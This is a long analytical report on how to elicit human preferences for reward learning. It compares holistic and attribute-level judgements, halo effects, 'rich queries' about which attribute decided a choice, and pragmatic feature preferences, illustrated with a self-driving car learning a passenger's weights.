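Agreement between judges matters when an algorithm pools answers from many people. *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006) tested whether rating criteria separately improves agreement. The US National Institutes of Health had refused to switch to separate ratings for grant proposals, saying that nobody had tested them on scientific material. At convention sessions, some participants gave each talk one overall rating and others rated it on five criteria. Separate ratings produced better agreement in four of six sessions, and the difference was significant in three of them and across all six combined. In a second study, which used posters, separate ratings again produced better agreement, but the difference was not significant.

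Those ratings also had a smaller variance in 35 of the 43 sessions the researchers compared, as one would expect from averaging. So the study is fair evidence for using five criteria on a scoring form, but it doesn't show that a judge is more reliable on any one of them.

An older experiment by Cornelius and Lyness shows that judging parts separately can improve one kind of reliability but not another. According to Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses* (2013), which reproduces the abstract and summarises the results, 115 workers rated their own jobs on 13 scales, twice, three to eight weeks apart. Some rated the job as a whole, while others rated each of its tasks and an algorithm combined their answers. The combined ratings agreed better between workers, but the overall ratings were just as stable over time, with correlations of about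 0.80 against 0.82. Both kinds matched the ratings of supervisors and job analysts equally well.

### Whether the parts say more about what people want

Validity is harder to test because the researcher needs something to compare the answers with. Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, used participants' own choices between pairs of colleges as the standard. Rankings built from separate ratings matched these choices better than overall ratings did when there were 10 colleges, but not when there were 60. For this report, that standard is a problem because the choices are themselves whole comparisons, whose reliability is in doubt.

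The combined ratings also followed the four facts given about each college more closely than the overall ratings did. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sum of four ratings, one for each fact, will almost always follow the facts more closely than a general impression does. Participants in all three experiments preferred giving overall ratings, so a car that asks its passengers to score five attributes after every trip may get more consistent data but from fewer people.

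Market research provides better evidence. Netzer and Srinivasan, in *Adaptive Self Explication*, stopped asking people to divide a fixed number of points among all of a product's attributes at once and instead asked a series of questions about two attributes at a time. In two studies, their method predicted preferences substantially better than the alternatives, even with a short questionnaire. The questions were about how much each attribute matters, not which option is better on it, so the results support small questions in general more than comparing options on one attribute. *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (1997), a doctoral thesis that compared AHP and SMARTS with an objective criterion and over time, concludes that how far "divide and conquer" holds depends on which measure of success the researcher picks.

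### Halo effects

The main objection to asking about each attribute separately is that the answers may not be independent. In the halo effect, an overall impression influences the judgement of each attribute. Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more strongly correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be.

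In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson tested whether an overall impression of someone affects ratings of his individual attributes. They showed 118 students a video interview with a college lecturer who spoke with a foreign accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. His looks, accent and mannerisms were much the same in both, but students who saw the warm version mostly found them appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Some who saw the cold version believed instead that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him. So asking people to ignore their overall impression probably won't be enough to keep it from affecting their ratings of single attributes.

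A similar problem affects judgements of text written by language models. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo prompted models to write more or less assertively and had crowdworkers mark specific kinds of error, including factual ones. Compared with the researchers' own more careful checks, crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the text was more assertive. Factual accuracy is about as well defined as an attribute can be, yet tone still affected how people judged it. A passenger might similarly judge a smooth drive to be safer than it is.

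The damage this does depends on the pair of drives. Suppose the passenger's answer about smoothness depends half on the real gap in smoothness and half on the gap in overall reward. Her weights are 0.55 for speed and 0.45 for smoothness, and β is 5. Drive V is slow but fairly smooth, with speed 0.2 and smoothness 0.5.

| Chance that she names the smoother drive | No halo | Half halo |
| --- | --- | --- |
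| X and Y (nearly tied overall) | 92% | 75% |
| X and V (X much better overall) | 73% | 44% |

For X and Y, her overall impression is almost neutral, so it weakens the effect of the real difference on her answer but barely biases it. For X and V, her liking for X outweighs the real difference, and most of her answers are wrong. Attribute questions may therefore be most reliable for evenly balanced conflicting pairs, which is also where whole comparisons are weakest. This assumes that her overall impression follows her reward function. If it comes from something else, such as a charming voice in the cabin, it can bias her answers even for a balanced pair.

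Halo effects can also make the data look better than they are. If most people like drive X for the same reason, they will agree that it is smoother, faster and safer, which will raise inter-rater reliability even though the ratings are less valid.

### Parts first or the whole first

A designer who wants both kinds of answer has to choose which to ask for first. A third group of workers in Cornelius and Lyness's study rated every task and then gave an overall rating themselves, instead of having an algorithm combine the task ratings. This was the least effective method on every measure. Alpha Architect puts the correlation between this group's two sessions at about 0.60.

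Son (2005), in *Holistic versus Analytical Processing in Preference Transitivity*, reports something similar for choices between products. People's preferences were more transitive (they contained fewer cycles) when they had thought about who would like each product than when they had thought about three of its features. Preferences were also more transitive when people had thought about why they would buy a product rather than how they would use it. In both studies, attention to the parts seems to have made people worse at judging the whole. These results are reasons not to ask for a whole comparison straight after attribute questions, but not reasons to avoid attribute questions when software combines the answers.

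Research on marking essays supports the same order. Singer and LeMahieu (2010), in *The effect of scoring order on the independence of holistic and analytic scores*, advise readers who must give both holistic and analytic scores to give the holistic score first. However, a passenger who has just chosen X may then persuade herself that it was smoother. Asking about attributes on different pairs of drives would probably avoid both problems, but it would take more viewing time.

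### Attributes that mean little on their own

Some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. In a 1996 experiment, Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay for two second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw both offered more for the larger one, about $27 against $19. People who saw only one offered more for the intact one, about $24 against $20. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. Hsee used the term "evaluability" for how easily an attribute can be judged on its own.

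This favours attribute comparisons over ratings of a single drive, since the second drive supplies the missing reference point. But the comparisons may not be valid, because a passenger rides in one car at a time, and a side-by-side video may draw her attention to a difference in braking she would never notice from the back seat.

Other attributes can't be judged from a video. Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *FARPLS*, interviewed 12 people who had compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans into bins. Participants said they would consider power use and contact force if they had the figures, but neither is visible on screen. Some dismissed specialist measures of arm performance as hard to interpret or unimportant. People asked about such an attribute might answer consistently even if they have no basis for their answers.

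### Separate labels for AI systems

In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, a method for training chatbots on human preferences in which crowdworkers judged separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmless. The crowdworkers agreed with each other about 69 percent of the time on helpfulness and 67 percent on harmlessness, compared with 62 percent when they gave a single overall preference.

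If guessing would produce 50 percent agreement, those figures are 19, 17 and 12 points above chance, a moderate gain. They measure agreement on one question at a time. If agreement on the two questions were independent, two annotators would match on both only about 46 percent of the time.

The format of the question seems to matter as well as its scope. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists in Chinese painting judge 150 works on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Each specialist rated single paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared paintings in pairs. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 is no agreement, 1 is identical rankings), averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings.

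In a breakdown by dimension, switching from ratings to comparisons raised W most for overall quality, by 0.275, and least for coloration, by 0.181. Zhao and colleagues argue that experts who give one overall rating differ in how they weight their criteria and in how they use the scale. Comparisons remove the differences in scale use. Participants in the older experiments by Arkes, Cho, and Cornelius and Lyness gave overall ratings, so part of the advantage of separate judgements in those studies may disappear when the alternative is an overall comparison, as it usually is in preference learning.

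When specialists saw the same pair again, they gave the same answers between 78.3 and 93.3 percent of the time, depending on the person. They also judged all the dimensions while looking at the same two paintings, so their overall impression of a painting may have influenced their answers on each dimension (a halo effect). The comparisons took about 108 expert-hours, compared with 7 for the ratings.

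### Helping people compare the whole

A designer can make the whole comparison easier instead of splitting the question. Lyu and colleagues found in interviews that people overlooked less obvious details, struggled to settle on criteria and lost focus over many pairs. They built FARPLS, a labelling system that marks where a robot's behaviour is unusual in some feature and takes the viewer to the relevant video frames. It starts with pairs that differ in varied ways, to help people form criteria early. It also gives people feedback on their consistency as they work.

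Forty-two people each compared 105 pairs of trajectories, using either FARPLS or a conventional screen. FARPLS users were significantly more consistent and found it easier to notice details and establish criteria. They took significantly longer but reported less boredom. Their mental workload was not significantly higher, although with so few people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Because FARPLS combines several aids, the experiment can't show which ones helped.

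Its highlights might also change what people care about. Someone who sees an unusual grip marked on every video may start to care about grips, and her answers would become more consistent without reflecting what she wanted beforehand. The person also still has to make the trade-off herself. Highlighting could help a passenger notice the lorry that one car followed too closely, but X and Y would still be just as evenly matched.

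## Asking which attribute decided the choice

After the passenger chooses between two whole drives, the car can learn more about her weights by asking which attribute was most responsible for her choice. Basu and colleagues call the comparison and follow-up question together a "rich query" in their 2018 driving study. The second answer should take her little extra time because she has already watched both drives.

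### How a reason changes the weights

The study uses the Bradley–Terry model for the choice and a similar formula for the reason, based on how much each attribute contributes to the difference in reward:

P(she names k) = exp(b · wₖ · |Δₖ|) / Σᵢ exp(b · wᵢ · |Δᵢ|)

Here Δₖ is the gap between the two drives on attribute k, wₖ is its weight, and the sum runs over all the attributes. The consistency parameter b belongs to this question alone, because people may be better or worse at giving reasons than at choosing. The algorithm then updates each candidate set of weights w with both answers:

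new probability of w ∝ old probability of w · P(choice | w) · P(reason | w)

Suppose the algorithm considers only two weightings of speed and smoothness, (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), and starts with both equally likely. Both consistency parameters are 5. The first drive scores 0.8 on speed and 0.7 on smoothness, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.2, so the first is better by 0.5 on both attributes and its reward is 0.5 higher under either weighting. The passenger will choose it 92 percent of the time under either weighting, so her choice leaves the odds at 50:50.

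Her reason does change the odds between the two sets of weights. If her weights are (0.8, 0.2), speed contributes 0.4 to the difference and smoothness 0.1, so she names speed with probability e² / (e² + e^0.5), or 82 percent. If her weights are (0.2, 0.8), that probability is 18 percent. The answer "speed" therefore moves the odds to 82:18, even though her choice between the two drives would have given the algorithm no information by itself.

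As printed, the formula for reasons works only if no weight is negative, because it takes the absolute value of the gap but keeps the sign of the weight. One of the study's seven attributes rewards driving in the right-hand lane, and a passenger who prefers the left lane has a negative weight on it. Suppose her lane weight is −0.6 and the drives differ by 0.5 on that attribute, while her weight on speed is 0.4 and the drives differ by only 0.1. The lane accounts for nearly all of her preference, yet at b = 5 the formula gives her a 15 percent chance of naming it. Taking the absolute value of the whole product raises this to 79 percent, and the paper does this in the formula it uses to estimate b from people's answers. Engineers can also redefine each attribute so that more is always better, but only if all passengers agree on which direction is better.

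### When the reason repeats the choice

Drives X and Y conflict, since X is 0.5 faster and Y is 0.5 smoother. The passenger picks X 82 percent of the time with weights of (0.8, 0.2) and 18 percent of the time with (0.2, 0.8). Here, the choice of X alone moves the odds between the two weightings to 82:18. If she then names speed, the algorithm multiplies by the same two percentages and the odds reach 95:5. The percentages are the same because, with two conflicting attributes and equal consistency parameters, the formulas for the choice and the named attribute are identical. Both depend only on how far the contribution of speed exceeds that of smoothness.

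Her reason is a second piece of evidence only if she considers the drives afresh when she gives it, so that she might name smoothness after picking X by mistake. In that case, 95:5 is correct. If she instead looks for something that justifies her choice, she will say "speed" whatever her weights are, because X beats Y only on speed. The odds should then stay at 82:18, but the algorithm would assign 95 percent probability to a conclusion that is right 82 percent of the time.

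Basu and colleagues call the independence of the two answers a "design choice". Independence allows for a passenger who picks the wrong drive but still identifies the attribute that matters. They also mention an alternative in which the reason depends on the choice, because people name only attributes that favour the drive they picked. Under this alternative, a passenger who picks X over Y always names "speed", so the reason adds no information.

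Independence implies that about 30 percent of the time, a passenger with either of these weightings will pick one drive and give the reason that favours the other. An experiment could check this. The real figure is probably much lower, since few people would say they took the quicker, rougher ride for its smoothness. If so, the algorithm is counting some evidence twice.

With more attributes, the passenger's reason can add information that the choice doesn't, even when the drives conflict. Suppose X is also 0.5 better at keeping its distance from other cars, and the algorithm must determine whether the passenger cares most about speed (weighted 0.6, with 0.2 each for smoothness and distance) or distance (weighted 0.6, with 0.2 each for speed and smoothness). X is better by 0.3 under both weightings, so the choice doesn't help tell them apart. The answer "speed" moves the odds to 73:27 in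 favor of the speed weighting, whether or not the model treats the answers as independent.

With three attributes, the most likely answer under the printed formula can be one that counted against her choice. Suppose her weights are 0.3 on speed, 0.3 on distance and 0.4 on smoothness. She prefers X because speed and distance together outweigh smoothness, but smoothness makes the largest single contribution, so the formula makes it her most likely answer. Asked why she chose X, she would more naturally name speed or distance, and the algorithm would then underestimate how much she cares about smoothness.

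Asking people which attribute decided their choice assumes that they know their reasons, but the students who rated a lecturer in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did not know theirs. A passenger who feels uneasy because the car is fast might instead blame the distance to the lorry in front.

### Choosing which drives to show

Like Sadigh and colleagues, Basu and colleagues have the algorithm choose each pair of drives, using a measure called expected volume removed. The probabilities of all the candidate weightings start with a total of one, the "volume". After the update for an answer, but before rescaling, the total has shrunk to p(a), the average chance of answer a across the candidates, so the answer has removed a volume of 1 − p(a). Averaging over the possible answers gives

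expected volume removed = Σₐ p(a) · [1 − p(a)] = 1 − Σₐ p(a)²

With the deciding-attribute question, each possible answer is a combination of a drive and an attribute. Two drives and seven attributes make 14 combinations.

The sum of squares is smallest when all the answers are equally likely, so the measure favours pairs whose outcome the algorithm can't predict. But an outcome can be unpredictable either because the algorithm doesn't know the passenger's weights or because she will be guessing. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that for whole comparisons the measure is highest when the options are identical. Their example is a robot that asks whether to reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. That question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but nobody can answer it.

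Their remedy is to maximise information gain, which subtracts the passenger's own uncertainty:

information gain = uncertainty about her answer − average uncertainty if her weights were known

The table applies both measures to the two candidate weightings used above, with uncertainty in bits.

| Pair of drives | Volume removed, choice only | Volume removed, choice and reason | Information gain, choice and reason |
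| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One better by 0.5 on both | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| X and Y (conflicting) | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Two identical drives | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0 |

Even with the deciding-attribute question added, volume removed still ranks identical drives first, because a passenger who sees no difference will name a drive and an attribute at random. The figures for X and Y also rely on independence. If her reason just repeats her choice, the information gain for X and Y falls from 0.51 to 0.31 bits, the same as for the pair without a conflict. An algorithm that assumes independence may therefore select conflicting pairs partly for information that it won't get.

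The 2018 study had some protection against useless questions because it drew them from a prepared pool of 7,000. Each drive in the pool was optimal for one of 19 plausible reward functions in one of 40 traffic scenes, so most pairs presumably differed visibly. In work that generates new trajectories for every question, Bıyık and colleagues attribute volume removal's practical success to its search procedure, which tends to stop at more useful pairs before it finds the identical ones.

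They also tested both measures on people, 15 in two simulators and 12 with a real robot. Participants rated the questions chosen by information gain as easier in all three settings. In the two simulators, participants also saw the resulting behaviour and preferred what was learned from those questions. More recently, *CRED* (2026) also has the algorithm pick the environment before it generates the two trajectories. The same route can cross different terrain in different environments, and a trade-off that never arises on an empty road may be obvious in traffic.

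### Simulated passengers

Basu and colleagues first tested the deciding-attribute question on simulated passengers, whose true weights they knew. The seven attributes were position in the lane, distance from the road's edge, alignment with the road, distance from other cars, speed, use of the right-hand lane and avoidance of reversing. For each of 20 sets of true weights, the algorithm asked up to 40 questions, either comparing whole trajectories alone or also asking which attribute decided the choice.

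The researchers measured the probability that the algorithm assigned to the true weights, and the total probability it assigned to weights close to them. They also compared its best guess with the true weights and calculated regret, which is the reward a passenger loses when the car acts on the learned weights instead of the true ones. The added question significantly improved all four measures with passengers who never erred, though the evidence was weakest for the best guess (p = 0.02). It also improved all four with passengers who made realistic errors.

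The next simulations varied how reliably passengers gave reasons, while the algorithm's assumed consistency stayed at a moderate b = 2.5. Performance ranged from about the level of comparisons alone, when the reasons were very noisy, to the level reached with perfect passengers. So a wrong guess about b seems to do limited damage, at least when the guess is cautious. The passengers' choices contained no errors in these runs, which made the algorithm's task easier.

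The simulations show that the method works if people answer roughly as the formulas describe. They don't test whether people do, because the simulated passengers followed the same formulas that the algorithm used to interpret their answers. In particular, each simulated reason was independent of the choice, so double counting could never occur.

### Why choices looked more consistent with the added question

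To find realistic error rates, Basu and colleagues ran a pilot with a few real users. They estimated a β of 1.6 for choices when users only compared drives and 5.65 when users also answered the added question, and the size of the gap surprised them. If two drives' rewards differ by 0.5, a user with a β of 1.6 picks the better drive 69 percent of the time, and a user with a β of 5.65 picks it 94 percent of the time. The estimated β for the reasons themselves was 3.8.

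The extra question may not have caused the improvement, because the two versions also showed people different drives. With the added question, the algorithm selected pairs that differed in very few attributes and by small amounts. Basu and colleagues point out that such pairs may be easier to compare. A pair that differs in only one attribute involves no conflict between attributes, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding the hard cases that motivated the method.

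The small differences could also have raised the estimate even if people answered no more accurately, because the same accuracy on smaller differences implies a larger β. Someone who picks the better drive 80 percent of the time would have a β of 1.6 if the rewards always differed by 0.87, and 5.65 if they always differed by 0.25.

Still, the question itself may have helped. A passenger who knows she will have to give a reason might watch more carefully, and the pilot users gave an average rating of 6.0 out of 7 when asked whether the extra questions had improved their ability to compare. Separating these explanations would take an experiment that shows everyone the same pairs but asks only some people the added question.

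Bıyık and colleagues made the preference for simple pairs explicit. They subtract a penalty from the information gain of each question, and the penalty is smallest when the drives differ much more in one attribute than in any other. They suggest that such questions may be easier to interpret. But a strong enough preference for these pairs would keep the algorithm from learning about trade-offs between attributes.

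### Letting people say "I don't know"

A passenger may know which drive she prefers without being able to say why. Basu and colleagues therefore let simulated passengers skip the second question when all the attributes contributed about equally. With seven attributes, this meant each had roughly an 8 to 21 percent chance of being named. When a passenger skipped the question, the algorithm learned from the choice alone.

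Letting passengers skip questions helped a little. For one true weighting, averaged over 100 runs of 40 questions, the probability assigned to the true weights rose from 0.012 to 0.016. The researchers then programmed the algorithm to account for when skips were likely, so that it could avoid those questions. This should have helped further, but the probability fell to 0.003. The total probability of weights close to the truth fell to 0.23, compared with 0.6 when passengers had to answer every question. Performance was then about as poor as without the deciding-attribute question.

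The paper suggests that volume removal interacts badly with this model of skipping, without explaining how. A possible explanation comes from the volume removal formula, which favours pairs for which all the reasons are nearly equally likely. Once the algorithm predicts skips on the most evenly balanced pairs, it may give the highest scores to pairs just beyond the threshold, where passengers give a reason but choose it almost at random. The result also comes from a single true weighting, so it may not hold for others.

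Bıyık and colleagues found the opposite when they modelled a similar answer. They let people say that two trajectories were "about equal" and gave this answer its own probability, which is 46 percent for two identical trajectories under their settings. Learning improved, even with volume removal, and simulated users made fewer wrong choices. Their option applied to the overall choice, not the reason, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Their algorithm also learned from "about equal", which indicates that the two rewards are close. The algorithm in the 2018 study discarded "I don't know", although a passenger who can't name a reason has revealed that no single attribute dominates.

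### Ten students choose a car

For the main user study, Basu and colleagues recruited 10 students with at least a year of driving experience. Each answered 20 questions of each type and could decline to give a reason. The researchers learned two reward functions per student, one from each type of question, and showed the student the resulting drives in 10 new scenes. Students chose the drive learned with the added question 74 percent of the time. They also rated it significantly higher on whether it matched what they wanted and expected, whether they would like to ride in the car, and whether it combined safety and efficiency well.

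This is reasonable evidence that the complete method works better for the same number of pairs. The complete method also selects pairs differently, so the 74 percent doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a reason. The two versions also differed in effort, because 20 questions with reasons require up to 40 answers. A version with 40 whole comparisons might have closed some of the gap, though the students would have had to watch twice as many drives.

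The students gave the extra question an average rating of 5.8 out of 7 for usefulness, and most felt it had helped them understand how the car worked. The attributes were all ones they could understand, such as speed and lane position. Basu and colleagues consider the need for such attributes the method's main limitation, since a passenger can't name an attribute that exists only as a pattern inside a neural network.

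### Inferring the attribute instead of asking

An algorithm can also try to infer the deciding attribute from a person's actions. In 2018, Bajcsy and colleagues proposed this for people who push a robot arm to correct its movement. A push usually changes several things at once. Someone who lowers the arm to bring a coffee cup closer to the table may also tilt the cup, and the robot has to determine which change the person intended. According to the abstract, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), the robot should identify a single feature behind each correction and learn only about that one.

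Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, describe the method in detail. The robot first extends the push into a complete trajectory that the person might have intended. It then calculates how much each attribute differs between this trajectory and its own plan. The usual method adjusts every weight in proportion to these differences:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + α · Δᵢ, for every attribute i

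Here α sets the speed of learning. The one-at-a-time method applies the same adjustment only to the attribute with the largest difference. If a push changes closeness to the table by 0.3 and uprightness by −0.2, the usual method raises the weight on closeness but also lowers the weight on keeping the cup upright, which the person then has to correct. The one-at-a-time method changes only the weight on closeness. But if the person's hand slips and uprightness changes by −0.4, the one-at-a-time method mistakenly lowers the weight on uprightness and leaves the weight on closeness unchanged.

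In simulation, the two methods performed identically when the person's pushes were perfect. When the simulated person tended to accidentally pull the cup towards herself, she had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 time steps with the usual method and 3.56 with the one-at-a-time method.

Twelve people then tried both methods on a real robot arm. When the robot had both the cup's angle and its height wrong, the one-at-a-time method learned better weights. When only the height was wrong, it preserved the cup's angle better but learned the height significantly worse. In both tasks it made fewer adjustments in the wrong direction, but people spent no less time or force on their corrections. The researchers had told participants how each method worked, so some may have adapted by trying to correct one thing at a time.

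Inferring the attribute avoids asking the person a question, but it adds no evidence, because the guess is based entirely on the push. It can only filter out the parts of the push that were probably accidental. A passenger's stated reason can provide information that her choice doesn't, as it did for the pair of drives without a conflict. The guess would be even harder to make in a car, because a tap on the brake slows the car, increases its distance from the car ahead and makes the ride less smooth, and the largest of these changes may not be the one the passenger wanted.

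Later work examines when and why people intervene. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) identifies three assumptions behind learning from corrections: that people intervene only when the robot's goal differs substantially from theirs, that they can tell when a correction is needed, and that they balance precision against physical effort. The study examines whether these assumptions hold when robots vary in competence and in how easily people can read their movements. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) uses the timing of a correction as further evidence of the person's goal.

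Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, combine inference with asking. Their algorithm measures how much each attribute varies across a person's demonstrations. If she always keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at very different distances, then either she doesn't care about the laptop or she wasn't paying attention to it. Her demonstrations don't show which, because a weight of zero and a consistency of zero on that attribute produce the same behaviour. So the robot tells her it is unsure about the distance to the laptop and asks for more demonstrations with that in mind. In tests with a real robot arm, people who received this explanation gave more informative demonstrations than those who received no guidance.

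Later the same year, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons. The robot names the uncertain attribute before the person chooses, instead of asking for her reason afterwards. The algorithm discards what the demonstrations suggested about that attribute, so it selects pairs that differ on it. It also assumes that she considers only that attribute when choosing.

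Twelve participants used four versions of the system, with and without the new way of selecting pairs and with and without the explanation. This is close to the experiment missing from the 2018 pilot. Each change improved the learned reward on its own, and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanation also made the choices easier and reduced participants' workload. However, the researchers had told participants what the robot should do, so the study measured how well the system recovered an assigned goal rather than their own preferences.

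Directing attention to one attribute also has a drawback. In simulations with one uncertain attribute, learning from these focused answers improved quickly and then declined, because the answers contained no information about how to balance that attribute against the others. Some participants noticed the same problem. One was unsure how much priority to give the named attribute, and another preferred to balance all the attributes herself.

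## Asking for a preference on each attribute

After choosing a drive, a passenger can also say which drive she preferred on each attribute, such as speed, smoothness and distance from other cars, and describe in her own words what mattered. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) combine all of these answers in one training procedure. They tested it on choices between mushrooms and between flights, but it applies to any options an algorithm can describe as a list of attribute values.

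### One loss for two kinds of answer

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the data, and training searches for the reward function with the smallest loss. Peng and colleagues mix a loss for whole comparisons with a loss for attribute comparisons:

loss = (1 − λ) · L_whole + λ · L_attributes

L_whole = − Σ log P(chosen option over the other)

L_attributes = − Σ Σₖ log P(preferred value of attribute k over the other value)

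The outer sums run over the pairs and the inner sum over the attributes. Both probabilities come from the Bradley–Terry model. L_whole compares the rewards of two complete options. L_attributes compares rₖ, the model's reward for a value of attribute k by itself. A complete option's reward is the weighted sum of these attribute rewards, which assumes that attributes can be added up. The mixing weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and 0.5 consistently worked best. The paper calls this weight β, but it is unrelated to the consistency parameter.

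Suppose the passenger picks X over Y, but prefers X's speed and Y's smoothness. Her attribute answers again give no information about the size of the weights, because if each rₖ is the attribute's score, L_attributes is 0.95 for any weights. Only her choice of X is evidence for a large weight on speed. L_whole falls from 0.64 with weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on smoothness to 0.51 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

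The answers about each attribute give the direction of the preference. Some passengers like a large gap to the car ahead, while others dislike it because other drivers cut in. With only comparisons of whole trajectories, an algorithm has to work out the direction and size of every weight at once.

### Learning from what people leave out

"Pragmatic" refers to how listeners infer more than a speaker says. If someone says she picked one of two mushrooms for its colour and shape, a listener will assume that its weight didn't matter. Her choice should then stay the same if the two mushrooms swapped weights, so the algorithm can add that imaginary pair to its training data without asking her.

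The paper gives an example with two attributes. A person chooses between

a₁ = ⟨0, 1⟩ and a₂ = ⟨10, 2⟩

and picks a₁, explaining that the first attribute mattered most. It might be how poisonous the mushroom is. The algorithm swaps the values of the second attribute, which gives

a₁° = ⟨0, 2⟩ and a₂° = ⟨10, 1⟩

and records that she would pick a₁° as well.

The difference in reward is −10w₁ − w₂ for the original pair and −10w₁ + w₂ for the extra pair. With only the original pair, lowering w₂ always improves the fit, because the person happened to pick the option with less of the second attribute. With both pairs, moving w₂ away from zero improves the fit on one pair but worsens it by more on the other. The best fit for any given w₁ is therefore w₂ = 0, so her silence about the second attribute becomes evidence that its weight is zero.

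The algorithm makes a new pair for every combination of swaps, so k unmentioned attributes give up to 2ᵏ − 1 new pairs. If a mushroom has six attributes and the person mentions one, a single answer can produce 31 new pairs.

### When silence means something else

A passenger may also leave out an attribute because the two drives don't differ on it. Suppose her weights are 0.3 on speed, 0.2 on smoothness and 0.5 on distance from other cars, and she compares drives P and Q:

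| | Speed | Smoothness | Distance | Her reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive P | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.69 |
| Drive Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| P with a new distance | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.39 |
| Q with a new distance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 |

She picks P and says it was faster. Distance matters most to her, but here it gave her no reason to prefer either drive. If the algorithm then assumes distance never matters to her, it can fill in any distances, such as those in the last two rows, and record that she would still pick P. With the distances in those rows and β at 5, she would pick P only 18 percent of the time. From enough pairs like this, the car would wrongly learn that she doesn't mind tailgating.

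Peng and colleagues describe this version but use a more cautious one, which swaps only the values that appear in the pair. If both values are 0.7, swapping them changes nothing, so equal attributes do no harm. Nearly equal attributes do very little, because the pull towards a weight of zero shrinks with the square of the gap between the values. The pull from a gap of 0.02 is about 1/625 of the pull from a gap of 0.5.

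The cautious version can still go wrong when several unmentioned attributes each matter a little. Say one drive beats another by 0.3 in reward on speed, 0.2 on smoothness and 0.2 on distance. The passenger picks it and mentions only speed, the biggest reason. When the algorithm swaps the other two attributes between the drives, the first drive's lead of 0.7 becomes a deficit of 0.1, but the algorithm still records that drive as her choice. The new labels are all guaranteed to be right only if the attributes she names outweigh the rest combined. A car that uses this method should therefore ask for every attribute that mattered, not just the main one.

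### Mushrooms and flights

The first experiments used simulated people. Each mushroom had six attributes (texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell) with three possible values each. Two of the true reward functions depended on one attribute, two on three attributes and two on all six. Their weights were whole numbers from −2 to 2. Peng and colleagues compared whole comparisons alone, whole comparisons with attribute comparisons, whole comparisons with swapped pairs, and all three together. They scored each learned reward by the probability it gave to the options that were truly best.

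The full combination needed the fewest pairs to learn an accurate reward, and whole comparisons alone did worst. Leaving out either the attribute comparisons or the swaps made the results slightly worse. The advantage was largest when few attributes mattered, which makes sense because there is nothing to swap when all six matter.

These results are counted per pair, but each pair in the full method takes several answers: one choice, six attribute comparisons and a description. When all six attributes matter, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 possible sets of weights. Attribute comparisons on a pair that differs in all six reveal the sign of every weight, which leaves 64 sets. Six comparisons of whole trajectories could narrow the field equally far only if each one halved the remaining candidates, which randomly chosen pairs will rarely do. Attribute questions therefore probably have an advantage per answer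 too, but it is smaller than the advantage per pair, and an algorithm that chose its whole-trajectory comparisons well might remove much of it. The simulated people also named exactly the attributes that mattered, so it was always correct to infer that an unmentioned attribute didn't matter.

For the flight-booking task, Peng and colleagues took 20 reward functions and people's written descriptions of them from an earlier dataset. The flights had eight attributes: price, arrival time, number of stops, longest stop and four airlines. One person wrote, "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". The language model GPT-4 marked which attributes each description treated as relevant, while the choices between flights were still simulated. The full method again needed fewer pairs than learning from whole comparisons alone, so it seems to tolerate some omissions and misreadings. But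 the descriptions quoted in the paper read like general rules, and leaving an attribute out of a general rule is better evidence that it doesn't matter than leaving it out of a remark about one pair.

### What the extra questions cost people

For the user study, Peng and colleagues recruited 36 people online, 12 per condition, and gave each person 30 pairs of mushrooms. One group only compared whole mushrooms, the second also compared them on every attribute, and the third did both and described what mattered. The third group's answers produced the most accurate rewards, again most clearly when few attributes mattered.

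In the simpler version, people compared attributes but gave no descriptions. They found it harder to describe their preferences (p = 0.02), took longer (p = 0.03) and reported more frustration (p = 0.01) than people who judged only whole mushrooms. People who also gave descriptions did not differ significantly from the comparison-only group on any of these measures. The paper concludes that describing what matters is more natural than giving feedback on every attribute.

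That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the design, since the people who gave descriptions also answered every attribute question and so did more work than the group that found the task harder. Perhaps thinking about what mattered made the attribute questions easier, but a chance difference between groups of 12 is at least as plausible. With groups this small, a one-tailed test like those in the study misses a difference of half a standard deviation about two thirds of the time. Two-tailed tests would double the p-values for difficulty and time to 0.04 and 0.06. The tests also compared each of these two groups with the comparison-only group, not with each other, so they don't show that adding descriptions made anything easier.

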